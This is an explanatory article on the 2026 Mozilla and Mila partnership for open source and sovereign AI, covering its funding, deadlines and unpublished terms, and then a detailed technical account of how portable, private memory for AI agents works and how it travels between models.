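# The Mozilla and Mila partnership on open source and sovereign AI

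## The two organisations and the terms they use

On 26 March 2026, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox web browser, and Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, announced a research partnership on open source and sovereign AI. Its first project was a private memory for AI agents that a user can carry from one model to another. On 17 September 2026 they added a larger project, a free software layer that lets a business, hospital or government run AI models on its own machines.

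### Mozilla

Mozilla consists of the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, which dates from 2003, and the companies it owns. Part of what the companies earn goes back to the Foundation for charitable work. Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox, MZLA Technologies makes the email program Thunderbird, Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups, and Mozilla.ai builds tools for developers who work with open models. *State of Mozilla 2025* gives Firefox about 200 million monthly users, while Mozilla (2025), a portfolio strategy dated June of that year, gives 145 million.

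Firefox funds nearly everything Mozilla does. It brought in US$658.5 million in 2024, most of it from search engines. Google pays Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine (heise online, *New sources of revenue sought*). According to Mozilla's strategy, about 85% of its revenue depends on search; It's FOSS (2025) attributes a similar share to Google alone. The charitable Mozilla Foundation also relies on the browser. In 2023 it received US$7.8 million in donations and grants, while Mozilla reported US$18.6 million in royalties from its own companies.

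That income now depends on an American court case. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals for six years but let it keep paying browser makers. In December he also required Google to renegotiate its default contracts every year, according to Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). The US authorities have since asked an appeals court to overturn Google's permission to make these payments. Mozilla warned in a legal brief in August 2026 that a ban might force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026).

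Mozilla, a partner in a project about independence from big technology companies, therefore gets most of its money through a deal with one of them. The software stays free regardless of who paid for it, but the deal affects how long Mozilla can keep paying. Mozilla has about US$1.4 billion in reserves and no debt, and plans to spend roughly US$650 million in 2026. At that rate, the reserves would last a little over two years without any income. Around a fifth of the 2026 spending, or US$130 million, is for open source and trustworthy AI.

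Mozilla's reasons for investing in AI are partly about its mission and partly financial. *Evolving Together* (2024) argues that data and AI have become building blocks of everyday digital tools, as the web did 25 years earlier, and that whoever controls them has a great deal of power over everybody else. Mozilla's 2025 strategy adds that a few large companies are using their scale, data and infrastructure to dominate the field. Mozilla also expected people to move from search engines to generative AI, shrinking search advertising and hurting companies that depend on search revenue. It aimed to increase its revenue from other sources by 20% a year, starting from about US$90 million in 2025.

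In that document, Mozilla was also fairly blunt about its weaknesses. It had few people with experience in AI, had been slow to turn ideas into results, with mixed success, and had "yet to become a player in its own right" in open source AI. It wanted a stronger presence outside the United States and more work with governments. Mila, a publicly funded research institute in Montreal, fits these needs fairly well.

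### Mila

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, founded Mila in 1993. According to BetaKit's *Mila teams up with Mozilla to build open-source AI tools*, it has since grown into a joint initiative of Quebec's academic institutions, including Université de Montréal and McGill University. Mila (2026) reports over 1,500 members and describes itself as the world's largest academic centre for deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind today's language models. Bengio is now its scientific adviser, Hugo Larochelle its scientific director and Valérie Pisano its president and chief executive. Mila typically produces research methods, such as the generative flow networks cited by the Government of Canada, which speed up the search for new drug molecules.

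Mila depends on public money. A federal registration from July 2025, in a database maintained by the Canadian newsroom IJF, lists C$21.2 million from public and publicly supported bodies. The largest amounts were C$7.9 million from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs national research programmes with federal money, C$7.2 million from Quebec's economy ministry and C$5.9 million from the federal industry department. The registration doesn't give a year for these amounts, so the total can't be used to estimate Mila's annual budget. According to Mila (2026), Quebec granted it another C$36 million in February 2026 for research and for training and attracting talent.

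Mila has two sister institutes, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton. The three are Canada's national AI institutes under a federal programme that began in 2017 with C$125 million. In the programme's second phase, each could receive up to C$20 million over five years to help businesses adopt AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The institutes have also recently taken on separate national roles. Amii runs a programme to teach Canadians about AI, and Mila is in charge of the open source part of the federal strategy.

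### The layers of an AI stack

An AI stack is everything that has to work for an AI system to answer a request. In March Mozilla divided it into compute, models, data and developer experience. A finer division makes it easier to see who controls what.

Mozilla's example for the September project is a small manufacturer that gives its staff a private assistant. A technician there might ask how tight the bolts on a cutting press should be and whether that changed after the last repair.

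She types the question into a chat window, which is the *application*. The *controls* first check who she is and which of the company's files she may see. The system then checks its *memory*, a store of notes from earlier sessions, and finds a note that she looks after press number four. A search program, one of the system's *tools*, searches the manuals and repair logs, which are the *data*, and retrieves the few passages that seem relevant. The application combines the question, the note and the passages into one text and sends it to the *serving software*, the program that loads the model onto the chips and queues requests from different users. The *model* is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer fixed during training. It uses the text to compute a likely next fragment, then the one after that, until the answer is complete. The *hardware* does the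 arithmetic. The controls may check and log the answer before it reaches her.

Real systems are more complicated than this example. The model often produces the search terms itself, for instance, so one question can pass through it several times. But the example shows how much of the work happens outside the model and who controls the system. If the manufacturer rents a closed model, which people can use only through its owner's service, somebody else owns the model, the serving software and the hardware. The manufacturer sends that outside party its question and the passages from its manuals each time, and the memory may be stored there too.

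Mozilla is betting on the software between the model and the user, which it called the "middle layer" in its strategy. It compared this layer with Linux in the 1990s, when the core of the free operating system already existed but most people couldn't use it until others bundled it with an installer and the usual programs. Mozilla thinks nobody has yet done the same for AI.

### Open weights and open source

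The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it, but may withhold the training data and code. Open source AI is a broader commitment, adapted from open source software, that people may use, study, change and share the system. News coverage tends to conflate the two. BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026) describes open source models as ones that people can typically download, tweak and use for free, which fits open-weight models but omits the freedom to study the system.

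The dispute is over what counts as the "source" of a model. An ordinary program's source is the text its programmers wrote, and anyone who has it can see how the program works and build it again. A model has no single equivalent. An engineer who has only the weights can run the model and adjust it with a little more training, but she cannot find out what it learned from, check the training data for poisoned or unlawfully copied material, or rebuild the model from scratch. Critics therefore compare a weights-only release to a finished program without its source code. The Free Software Foundation took this position in October 2024, arguing that a machine-learning application is not free unless its training data is also free.

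That same month, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open source software, took a middle position in a definition for AI. Mozilla had earlier joined others in calling for standards. The definition requires developers to publish the weights, the code and a description of the data good enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but not the data itself. The practical argument for this is that much training data is private, like medical records, or belongs to other people, and very few models would qualify under a stricter rule. Critics reply that a description of the data is no substitute for being able to examine it.

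Mozilla has since moved away from the yes-or-no question. *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published by Mozilla on 20 August 2026, presents a framework that its president, Mark Surman, and others had published in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts. Its users record how open each component of a system is (data, code, weights, documentation and so on), so a system can be open on weights and closed on training data. Under the framework, safety cannot be judged from the model alone, because the safeguards and governance around it matter just as much. The framework deliberately sets no correct level of openness.

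This gives a buyer more information than a label would. It is also convenient for a partnership that plans to run other people's models, because it rules none of them out. It does not answer the critics' objection about the name.

The difference hardly matters to the technician, because weights are enough to run an assistant in-house. It matters to anyone who has to audit the model. It also matters over time, because a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them but cannot make the next model out of them. Mozilla listed this among the threats in its 2025 strategy, which would be obsolete if the large technology companies and Chinese developers stopped releasing open models and no public ones took their place.

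### Sovereignty, agents, memory and lock-in

Sovereign AI is AI that a country or an institution can run and govern without the permission of a foreign company or state. In its strategy, Mozilla describes it as AI that governments and communities "can own and control". Its leaders often describe the choice as one between renting AI and controlling it. Before a summit in New Delhi in early 2026, Mozilla (2026) argued that when a few corporations rent AI to everyone else, those corporations decide who gets it, on what terms and at what price.

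BetaKit wrote that the partners were exploring a Canadian-made stack, but where a component comes from is a separate matter from who can switch it off. A hospital in Montreal could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without needing anyone's permission to continue, while a Canadian company could sell a service that runs entirely on rented American machines, whose owner would have some control over it. The word "sovereign" is also applied to both nations and single institutions, and what satisfies a small manufacturer may fall well short of what a government needs.

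An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as search, files or other programs. The assistant in the example would be an agent if, besides answering questions, it opened the repair log, compared it with the manual, found a discrepancy and drafted a work order for the technician to approve.

Agent memory is information that a system stores outside the model between sessions and gives back to it when relevant. Agents need it more than chat windows do because their work stretches over days and across files. The model's parameters do not change during conversations, so anything it appears to recall from last week is text that another program saved and gave it again. This memory often belongs to the company that owns the model, although nothing in principle requires that, since it is stored separately.

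Losing memory is one source of lock-in, the difficulty of changing provider that keeps a user with the current one. Developers who have written software around one company's interface also have to rewrite parts of it to leave, and this kind of lock-in is a major concern of Mozilla's strategy. But ordinary users notice the loss of memory first. Pisano told BetaKit that many people find it hard to switch between providers without losing the context built up in their conversations. Portable memory, which is agent memory stored so that a different model or provider can use it, would remove that obstacle. The manufacturer could change models and still have the note about press number four.

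## What was agreed, who pays and what is due

### The March agreement

Mila and Mozilla published almost identical announcements on 26 March 2026, with many aims and very few terms. They promised to develop technology that reduces dependence on closed systems and allows more transparency and accountability. In their view, much of an open stack already existed, but there were gaps in the layers that determine whether AI is private, trustworthy and suited to many languages and cultures. They also hoped to help middle powers cooperate, meaning countries such as Canada that have less influence than the United States or China. They argued that open source projects have long let people in different countries and legal systems work on the same technology.

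None of these aims came with a measure or a deadline, so it would be hard to show that the partners had missed one. The first project is easier to hold them to. The announcement placed it at the "intersection of trust and usability" and mentioned private memory for agents as part of it. Pisano was more specific in interviews. She told BetaKit that the partners hoped to build an open source tool that lets people carry their conversation data from one model to another. In April she called the loss of that context "a big cost", as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Mozilla’s open source AI alliance is taking on Big Tech*, an article for the Canadian business newsroom The Logic. Mozilla already had a free tool, Any-LLM, that lets developers swap one model for another, and portable memory is meant to fill one of the remaining gaps.

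Neither organisation put a sum in its announcement. A Mila spokesperson told BetaKit that Mozilla was investing an initial C$1 million in the first research project and would also provide "extensive engineering collaboration". The engineering could easily be worth more than the money. On the plausible assumption that an experienced engineer costs C$200,000 a year with overheads, C$1 million would pay for five engineers for one year. Mozilla hasn't said how many of its own engineers are working on the project or for how long, so the total value of its contribution can't be calculated.

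Mila would supply the research methods, and Mozilla would bring its experience of open source, its developer community and its sense of what makes software spread. Hemmadi reports that Mila produced 0.67% of the top papers at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine-learning conference, compared with 2.82% for Google, 1.84% for Meta and 0.2% for Anthropic. Mila's share looks respectable for an academic institute, though Hemmadi cites it as a sign of how small Mozilla's allies are. Large companies now publish less of what they find, so the comparison may understate their research, and a count of papers is a poor guide to whether an institute can ship a product.

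In March, Pisano hoped the collaboration would last several years, and both organisations said they had designed it to grow, but they had publicly committed to only one project. In April, Hemmadi reported that they would spend the coming months working out which open source AI components were already available and where the gaps were. The September initiative came out of that work.

### The September initiative

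Mila and Mozilla announced the foundation layer on 17 September 2026 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. Mozilla said the goal was to "make owning your AI as easy as renting it". The layer consists of an open standard and a reference implementation. The standard is a set of published specifications that would let an organisation replace any component of its stack with a better one. The reference implementation is a working system that an organisation can install on machines of its choice.

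Mozilla said that over the previous six months the two teams had designed the architecture, chosen the open source components for each layer and tested that the whole system worked end to end. That suggests some kind of prototype existed by September. Mozilla gave no results, so it is hard to tell how good the prototype was. "Works end to end" can describe anything from a demonstration on one researcher's machine to a system that a hospital could rely on.

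Mozilla, one of two organisations putting in money, is providing an initial C$5 million (between US$3.5 million and US$4 million). Its own post gives the amount only as "$5 million", which could mean US dollars since Mozilla is based in San Francisco, but BetaKit's *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (2026) gives both September sums in Canadian dollars.

The C$5 million is a modest commitment for Mozilla as a whole, at about 3% of the US$130 million it set aside for open source and trustworthy AI in 2026. It would be a much larger one for the Mozilla Foundation, the group's charity, alone. *Mila and Mozilla launch project* (Hemmadi, 2026) attributes the money to the foundation behind Firefox, but "foundation" may just be shorthand, and Mozilla's post doesn't specify which part of the group is paying. If the Foundation is paying, the sum equals about a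 seventh of its 2023 income from donations, grants and royalties, and paying that much every year would noticeably affect its budget.

At the same assumed salary, C$5 million would pay for 25 years of one engineer's work, or a team of twelve for about two years. Hemmadi's earlier article compared the allies with OpenAI, which had raised about US$186 billion, and Anthropic, with US$61 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair to the project, because those companies spend heavily on training models, while the foundation layer will run models that others have already trained. A dozen good engineers can write a lot of connecting software in two years, particularly if most of the components exist. It is much more doubtful whether they can also make it secure, document it and help a few hundred small organisations install it.

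The other funder is Hypertec, a Montreal company that supplies computing infrastructure. It has committed C$1 million for the first year, specifically to speed up the first Canadian deployments of the foundation layer on Hypertec hardware. Mozilla says the company will help take the project from research and a reference implementation to use by businesses and institutions.

Hypertec has a commercial interest in this because it sells AI servers. A manufacturer that runs its own model has to buy or rent servers, while one that rents a closed model needs none of its own. That interest is useful to the partners, because a hardware supplier has customers and installation staff that a research institute lacks. But if every early deployment runs on Hypertec's machines, the engineers will fix the faults that appear on those machines first, and the software may work less well on other hardware, even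 if no one intends that. Mozilla says an organisation will be able to install the system on whichever machines it chooses. A successful installation on another supplier's hardware would be good evidence for that and would cost little to arrange.

The division of work also changed between March and September. In March, Mila was to supply the research and Mozilla the expertise to turn it into something people use. Now Mila leads the technical delivery and coordination, while Mozilla contributes technical expertise and the initial funding. The same post also says that the two will lead the work together, so the division may be less strict in practice. Mila, an academic institute, has therefore taken responsibility for delivering software that small businesses and charities can run every day. It has experience turning research into applied tools, but that is different from being responsible for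 a product.

### The federal money

The Canadian government supports the initiative, but as of 17 September it had not decided how much it would pay. Mozilla's headline mentioned "Canadian government support" and BetaKit called the project government-backed, which could suggest to readers that Ottawa had already put money in.

The government released its national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. The strategy made open source AI a federal priority and promised that Canada would lead an international effort to invest in it. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists the commitments that affected Mila and its sister institutes, including C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses and funding for roughly 70 more research chairs. It gives no amount for open source. In its response to the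 strategy, Mila welcomed dedicated funding for open source projects in the public interest and said that this commitment matched its partnership with Mozilla, but it also gave no figure.

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI and digital innovation, announced the collaboration with Mozilla at the September press conference. He declined to give a final number for the money for Mila's open source role but said "it's in the tens of millions", according to BetaKit. Pisano confirmed that Mila was still negotiating. No final figure appears to have come out since.

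Besides leaving the amount open, Solomon did not say what share of the money would go to the foundation layer or over how many years the government would pay. The money is for Mila's work on open source AI in general, so Mila could spend some of it on other open source projects and still do what the government asked. C$30 million over two years would support a large engineering team, but over ten years it would pay for about fifteen people. By comparison, Amii's teaching programme already has a budget of C$13 million.

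Even so, the federal contribution could change the project. "Tens of millions" normally means at least C$20 million, more than three times what Mozilla and Hypertec are contributing together. If even half of that reached the foundation layer, the Canadian government would be its largest funder, and it would make sense for a Canadian institute to be in charge. If the talks failed or dragged on, the partners would have about C$6 million, including C$1 million tied to deployments on Hypertec's machines.

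Public money on this scale is also roughly what Mozilla had been asking for. In April, Surman called on Canadian governments, pension funds and venture capitalists to invest in open source AI, and pointed to the French developer Mistral's support from government agencies and industrial companies such as ASML. He told Hemmadi that about a fifth of Mozilla's 1,200 employees work in Canada. Mozilla's C$5 million can be read partly as seed money, enough to start a project that a government could join. Mozilla calls it an "initial" investment to "kick off" the work, which fits that reading but doesn't oblige Mozilla or anyone else to invest more.

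### What is due and when

The firmest deadline is for working technical standards, which Mila and Mozilla told BetaKit they expected to publish within six months, or by about 17 March 2027. Mon Carnet, a French-language technology outlet in Quebec, reports a more demanding schedule, with reference implementations due in the same six months and a further goal to be met in two years.

The difference between the two reports matters. A standard is a document that states precisely what, for example, a search tool must accept and return, and a few experienced people can write a decent first version in half a year. A reference implementation is a program, which has to run on somebody's machine, block unauthorised staff from the payroll files and still work after an upgrade. If only the specifications appear in March 2027, the partners will have kept the promise reported by BetaKit but not the one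 reported by Mon Carnet.

"Working" can also be read in more than one way. The partners could fairly use it for a draft that their own software follows. A stricter reading would require that an outside developer could build a component from the published text alone and have it fit into the system on the first try, or nearly so. The stricter test is more useful because the purpose of the standard is to let other people replace parts.

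The promises so far, with the dates attached to them, are as follows.

| Promise | When made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Open source tool for portable memory | March 2026 | No date |
| Analysis of what open source AI offers and lacks | April 2026, in Hemmadi | "The coming months" |
| Open source AI as easy to use as ChatGPT or Claude | April 2026, Surman in Hemmadi | "The next year or two", so between April 2027 and April 2028 |
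| Working technical standards | September 2026, in BetaKit | About 17 March 2027 |
| Reference implementation | September 2026 | About 17 March 2027, according to Mon Carnet |
| First Canadian deployments on Hypertec hardware | September 2026, in Mozilla | No date, but Hypertec's money covers the first year |
| Federal funding for Mila's open source work | September 2026, Solomon in BetaKit | No date; under negotiation |

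Surman's goal is the most ambitious item and the hardest to check. A new ChatGPT user only has to open a web page and type. Somebody in the manufacturer's office would first have to install the foundation layer, connect it to the company's files and decide who can see what. The technician might then find it as easy to use as ChatGPT, but the person who maintains it would not. Whether the partners meet the goal therefore depends on whose ease of use they measure. Surman spoke of businesses, governments and consumers together and didn't specify.

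The memory tool was the partnership's first project, and it still has no deadline. That is fairly normal for research, where nobody knows in advance which approach will work, but it means the tool could be delayed for a long time without the partners breaking a promise.

### What the partners have not published

The contract between Mila and Mozilla does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how long Mozilla's commitment lasts, whether it pays the C$5 million at once or in stages as the work progresses, or what happens if one side withdraws. Mozilla calls the money an investment, which usually implies a return. The money may simply be a grant, since the product is free software and neither partner has mentioned a company in which Mozilla would hold shares.

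The partners also haven't named a licence, and that choice will affect users more than anything else in the contract. They have promised open source software, but open source licences differ in what they require of people who build on the code. Under a permissive licence, a company could improve the foundation layer and sell the result as a closed product. Businesses like having that option, which helps software spread, but the product's customers could be locked in again. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Mozilla wrote a well-known compromise, the Mozilla Public License, which requires people to share their changes to the original files but lets them combine those files with their own closed code. It would be an obvious candidate, although the partners don't have to choose it.

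A standard raises a related problem with patents. Even when a specification is public, a contributor who holds a patent on a method it requires could demand payment from everyone who implements it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many web standards, deals with this by asking participants to license such patents for free. Mozilla has compared the foundation layer to the free software on which the web was built, so it would be natural to expect a similar commitment from Mila, Mozilla and Hypertec alongside the first specifications.

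Whoever holds the copyright to the results can release later versions under different terms, although the versions already published stay free. Ownership could be complicated here because Mila grew out of a partnership between universities, which often have their own rules about what their researchers create. A federal funding agreement may also add conditions.

It is also unclear whether the C$5 million includes the C$1 million from March. Mozilla called the September announcement a "fresh investment" that builds on the earlier work, which suggests the sums are separate and Mozilla has committed C$6 million in all. But the wording doesn't rule out a total of C$5 million, part of which may already have been spent on the memory project.

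Nobody outside the partnership seems to know who is doing the work. Pisano said earlier in the year that Mila had dedicated a team of researchers to the effort, Hemmadi reported, but did not name them or say how many there were. Mozilla's September post refers to Mila's community of close to 2,000 researchers and professionals, but that is the size of the whole institute. It would be more useful to know how many of them spend most of their week on the foundation layer.

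## Building a private memory that moves between models

Someone who has used the same chatbot for a year has usually told it what her job is, which projects she is working on, and that she hates long answers. If she changes provider, she has to start over. She loses more the longer she has used the chatbot, because tools like ChatGPT improve by gathering data about people's preferences, their tasks and the settings they work in, as Hemmadi explains. Valérie Pisano of Mila wants the partnership's first project to solve this problem.

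Mila and Mozilla have disclosed very little about how their memory will work, and they do not appear to have published any code, data format or plan for protecting the memory. Mozilla wrote in March of "private memory architectures for AI agents", while Pisano spoke to BetaKit of portable conversation data, and these might not be the same thing. Conversation data could just mean transcripts of old chats, which most providers already let people download. A memory architecture would also cover what a system picks out of those chats, where it keeps the result and who can read it. Most agent memories work in roughly the same way, and Mila and Mozilla will face the same choices as other developers even if their design turns out to be unusual.

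### How a remark becomes a memory

The technician at the small manufacturer tells her assistant, "I've been on number four since Martin retired, so just send me the checklists for that one."

A program first has to decide whether the remark is worth recording, because saving too much fills the store with trivia and saving too little still makes her repeat herself. It can wait for her to say "remember this", or a model can pick out of the conversation whatever seems likely to matter later. ChatGPT does both, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Smart Window, Firefox's optional browsing mode with an AI assistant, also has a memory, but the user can't ask it to remember a particular thing. According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, the browser updates its memories in the background, for example after the user has visited 30 new pages or sent ten new messages, and filters help to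 keep out sensitive topics such as health and finance.

A model then condenses the remark into a note, perhaps "Looks after cutting press no. 4". The note is easier to search than the original, but it leaves out Martin, who might be the person to phone if the press had a problem. Notes can also be wrong. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* gives the example of someone who searches for vegan restaurants, chats about vegan substitutions and asks whether Oreos are vegan. The assistant may infer an interest in veganism, but the person might just be expecting a vegan guest. A well-designed system keeps the date and a link to the original conversation with each note, so that someone can check it.

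The system also needs an index to find the note among thousands of others. An index of words works if she types "press", but not if she asks about "that machine in the corner that keeps jamming". Many systems therefore compute an embedding of each note, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents its meaning. Embedding models give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a program can compare meanings by comparing numbers.

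When she asks a question, the system computes an embedding of that too, scores every note by how close its embedding is to the question's, and retrieves the best few. Recent notes and exact word matches may get extra points. If the right note isn't retrieved, she gets no warning, and the answer reads as though she had never mentioned press number four.

The application adds the retrieved notes to the model's input along with her question. Because the notes are ordinary text, any other language model could use them too, which makes the memory portable.

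Correcting and deleting notes is probably the hardest part. When the technician moves to press number seven half a year later, the system has to replace the old note rather than add a second one. Some notes go out of date by themselves. OpenAI gives the example of a birthday party "next Saturday", which is wrong by Sunday. Storing the actual date would fix that note, but nothing in the technician's old note shows that she has changed machines. Firefox partly handles this by letting memories expire unless the user's later activity suggests they still matter.

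Deleting a memory is difficult because copies of the information accumulate. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In Firefox, clearing the browsing history does not delete the memories that came from it. A system that recorded the source of each memory could at least offer to delete the memory and its source together.

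OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. A company can achieve all three without letting the memory leave its service, so better memory from a closed provider may well increase lock-in.

### What retrieval saves

Suppose after a couple of years the technician's memory holds 2,000 records of 60 tokens each. A token is a fragment of text that a model processes, about three quarters of an English word, so 60 tokens make two or three sentences. The whole memory is 2,000 × 60 = 120,000 tokens. If the system retrieves only the ten most relevant records, it adds 10 × 60 = 600 tokens to each request, or 1/200 of the whole memory.

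At 50 questions a day, the first approach uses 6 million tokens and the second uses 30,000. At an assumed price of US$1 per million input tokens, her questions would cost the company US$6 a day with the first and three cents with the second. Providers often charge less for repeated input, which narrows the gap, and for a company that runs its own model, the difference is in waiting time and electricity. Even then, it makes little sense for the model to process a short book's worth of text before answering a question about bolts.

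Retrieval can miss a record that matters, because the ten records it sends are only 0.5% of the memory. If the record about the longer bolts on press number four ranks eleventh, the model never receives it. Many current models can accept 120,000 tokens at once, so sending the whole memory is possible. For someone with only 100 records it would be sensible, because 6,000 tokens cost little, the system needs no index, and the memory fits in a text file that she can email to herself.

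### Five forms of memory and how well they travel

A system can keep what it has learned about a person in several forms, and many systems use more than one.

| Form | Can another model use it? | Privacy | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Yes, any language model | The user can check and edit it, but anyone who gets the file can read it | Small memories and preferences |
| Structured records: text with fields for date, source, permitted readers and so on | Yes, if both programs interpret the fields in the same way | Programs can filter, expire or delete single records | Large or shared memories |
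| Embeddings | Only with the same embedding model | People can't read them, but attackers can sometimes recover much of the text | Searching the records |
| Cached model states | In practice, only with the same model | People can't read them, and removing one fact usually means computing them again | Long texts that a system uses repeatedly |
| Changed weights | In practice, only with the same base model | Hard to inspect, and single facts are hard to remove | Habits and style more than exact facts |

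Cached model states are intermediate results that a model computes while it processes a text. The serving software can keep them to avoid processing the same text again, which saves a lot of time. Changed weights come from training the model a little further on the user's own material. Developers often put the changes in a small add-on file, but the file works only with that model.

The forms also differ in size. The technician's 2,000 records take up about half a megabyte as text. Embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes per number, would add about 8 megabytes. A typical model with 8 billion parameters might keep 128 kilobytes of cached state for every token, so the cache for the whole memory would take up about 16 gigabytes, more than 30,000 times as much as the text. The cache would fit on a memory stick, but no other model could use it.

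Embeddings don't transfer between models, even though a note means the same thing whichever model processes it. Embedding models are trained only to put similar texts close together. This leaves open what each number in an embedding represents, so the numbers will almost always represent different things in different models.

A simplified example uses embeddings with only two numbers. Model A gives (1, 0) to notes about maintenance and (0, 1) to notes about holidays, while model B does the reverse. Each works well by itself. But suppose the manufacturer keeps the embeddings it made with A and starts using B for the questions. When the technician asks about bolts, B turns her question into (0, 1), and the closest stored note is about a holiday. The system retrieves it with a perfect score and no error message. Real models often also produce embeddings of different lengths, which makes the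 comparison fail outright. That is safer because somebody will notice.

The remedy is to recompute every embedding from the text with the new model. For 120,000 tokens, this should take an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. Researchers have had some success translating embeddings between models, but there is little reason to do this when the text is available. An owner who kept only the embeddings has a serious problem, because she can't recompute them without the text.

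Changing the model that writes the answers doesn't have to cause any of this. The embedding model is usually a separate and much smaller program, so the manufacturer could keep it and replace only the answering model. But if the old provider ran both models, the manufacturer loses the index when it switches providers. Running a small open-weight embedding model on its own machine would avoid that.

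All this favours a fairly simple design, in which the master copy is readable text with a few fields, and a program can delete and rebuild everything else. Mila may have found something cleverer. A research institute would have good reason to study cached states or changed weights, which can hold things that are hard to put into words, but it would then have to explain how a user moves them to a different model.

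### One record before and after a change of model

In this invented record, the manufacturer has replaced both the model that answers and the embedding model.

| Field | With the old models | With the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Looks after cutting press no. 4. | Same |
| Source | Chat, 12 May 2026 | Same |
| Check again after | 12 November 2026 | Same |
| Permitted readers | Maintenance assistant | Same, if the new software enforces it |
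| Embedding model | A, 768 numbers | B, 1,024 numbers |
| Embedding | 0.12, −0.48, 0.33, … | −0.07, 0.21, 0.55, … |

The fields are more easily lost than the text. If the new software doesn't support limits on who can read a note, it may import the note without its restriction, and a memory that only the maintenance assistant could read becomes available to everything. The date can also be lost, in which case a note that the technician would have had to confirm in November stays in the store as a permanent fact.

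Even a perfect copy of the memory doesn't guarantee that a new model will behave like the old one. Given the note "prefers short answers", one model may write a single sentence and another three paragraphs. The old assistant may also have suited the user for reasons that nobody wrote down. The user will still have to get used to the new model.

### Who can still read a private memory

Storing memory on the user's own device is the most obvious way to make it private. The provider then has no central database for a hacker to steal or a court to demand. But if the model runs somewhere else, the device has to send part of the memory there for the model to use it.

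Firefox is a good example because Mozilla describes where the data goes at each step. Smart Window stores its memories on the user's device, but by default it creates them by sending browsing and chat history to a Mozilla server, which processes the data and returns the memories. Mozilla says it keeps none of this data. When the user asks a question, the browser sends the full prompt, including any relevant memories and pages, to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to another company's model. That company receives the text, but it sees Mozilla's IP address instead of the user's.

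Hiding the address helps less if the text identifies her. There may be only one person in Quebec who looks after that press and is also training for a particular marathon. The model's host also gets a little more of the memory with each request. At ten records per request, 200 requests could in principle expose all 2,000 records. In practice the same records would come up repeatedly, so the host would see fewer than 2,000, but it would see the most useful ones first. Whether it can link the requests depends on what identifiers come with them and what it logs.

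Memories can also reach a search engine. Mozilla says that if the assistant decides a question is a search, it may use relevant memories to tailor the query, which the user's search provider then processes. ChatGPT may similarly use a person's location or diet to tailor a search. A user who thinks only about who hosts the model could easily miss this.

Firefox users can connect Smart Window to their own model, so requests don't pass through a Mozilla server. If that model runs on the same computer, the memories can stay there too, apart from anything included in web searches. This is the most private option, but it requires a decent computer and some patience, and a smaller model may write worse notes.

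Encrypting the memory file protects the technician if someone steals her laptop, and encrypting the connection protects her from others on the same network. If only she holds the key, a provider can also copy the memory between devices without being able to read it, as Firefox already does with bookmarks and passwords, but she may lose the memory if she loses the key. None of these measures hides a note from whoever runs an ordinary model, because the model needs the decrypted text. Some hosts run models in protected areas of a chip that are supposed to keep the operator out, but the user then has to trust the chip's maker and the software inside.

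Permissions limit which applications can read which records. The maintenance assistant needs records about press number four, but not a note about the technician's pay dispute. *Context portability needs unusual partnerships*, a blog post from the start-up Fabric, proposes a layer that belongs to the user, where she decides what each company can see and for how long, and can revoke access later. Revoking access blocks future requests but can't take back text that an application has already copied, so the first decision to share matters more than the option to revoke it.

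The program that holds the memory has to enforce these permissions, because a model that has already received a note may repeat it even if told not to. Similarly, ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the original. Careless permissions can expose much more than stored memories. The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that many users give OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, their local files and the passwords to their online services. The initiative, which promotes the safe transfer of personal data, calls this "a wildly insecure path" but acknowledges that people take it because they get something valuable in return.

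A local memory can also surprise its owner. When OMG! Ubuntu (2026) tried an early preview of Smart Window, the reviewer found memories based on searches and visits from months before he had switched the feature on. He found this creepy, even though the memories were on his own computer, where Mozilla couldn't see them. According to Mozilla's help page, Firefox may create the first set of memories from up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first.

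### Moving memory between the large providers

People can already move some memory from one closed provider to another. Usually, the user asks her old chatbot to list everything it has stored about her and pastes the answer into the new one.

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for exporting every memory from the old service, with dates where available and in the user's own words where possible, without summarising or omitting anything. Claude then extracts what seems important and stores it as separate entries, which the user can review. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that imports may not always work. Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may leave out personal details. To leave Claude, a user can view the memory in settings or ask Claude for a verbatim copy, then take the text to another service.

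The weak point is that the old chatbot writes the list, and it may leave things out or make them up. Anthropic's prompt asks for confirmation that the list is complete, but the same chatbot provides it. OpenAI says that even ChatGPT's memory summary may not include every detail the system can use. This probably doesn't matter much for a few dozen preferences, since the user can read the list and spot what is missing, but she can't do that with 2,000 records.

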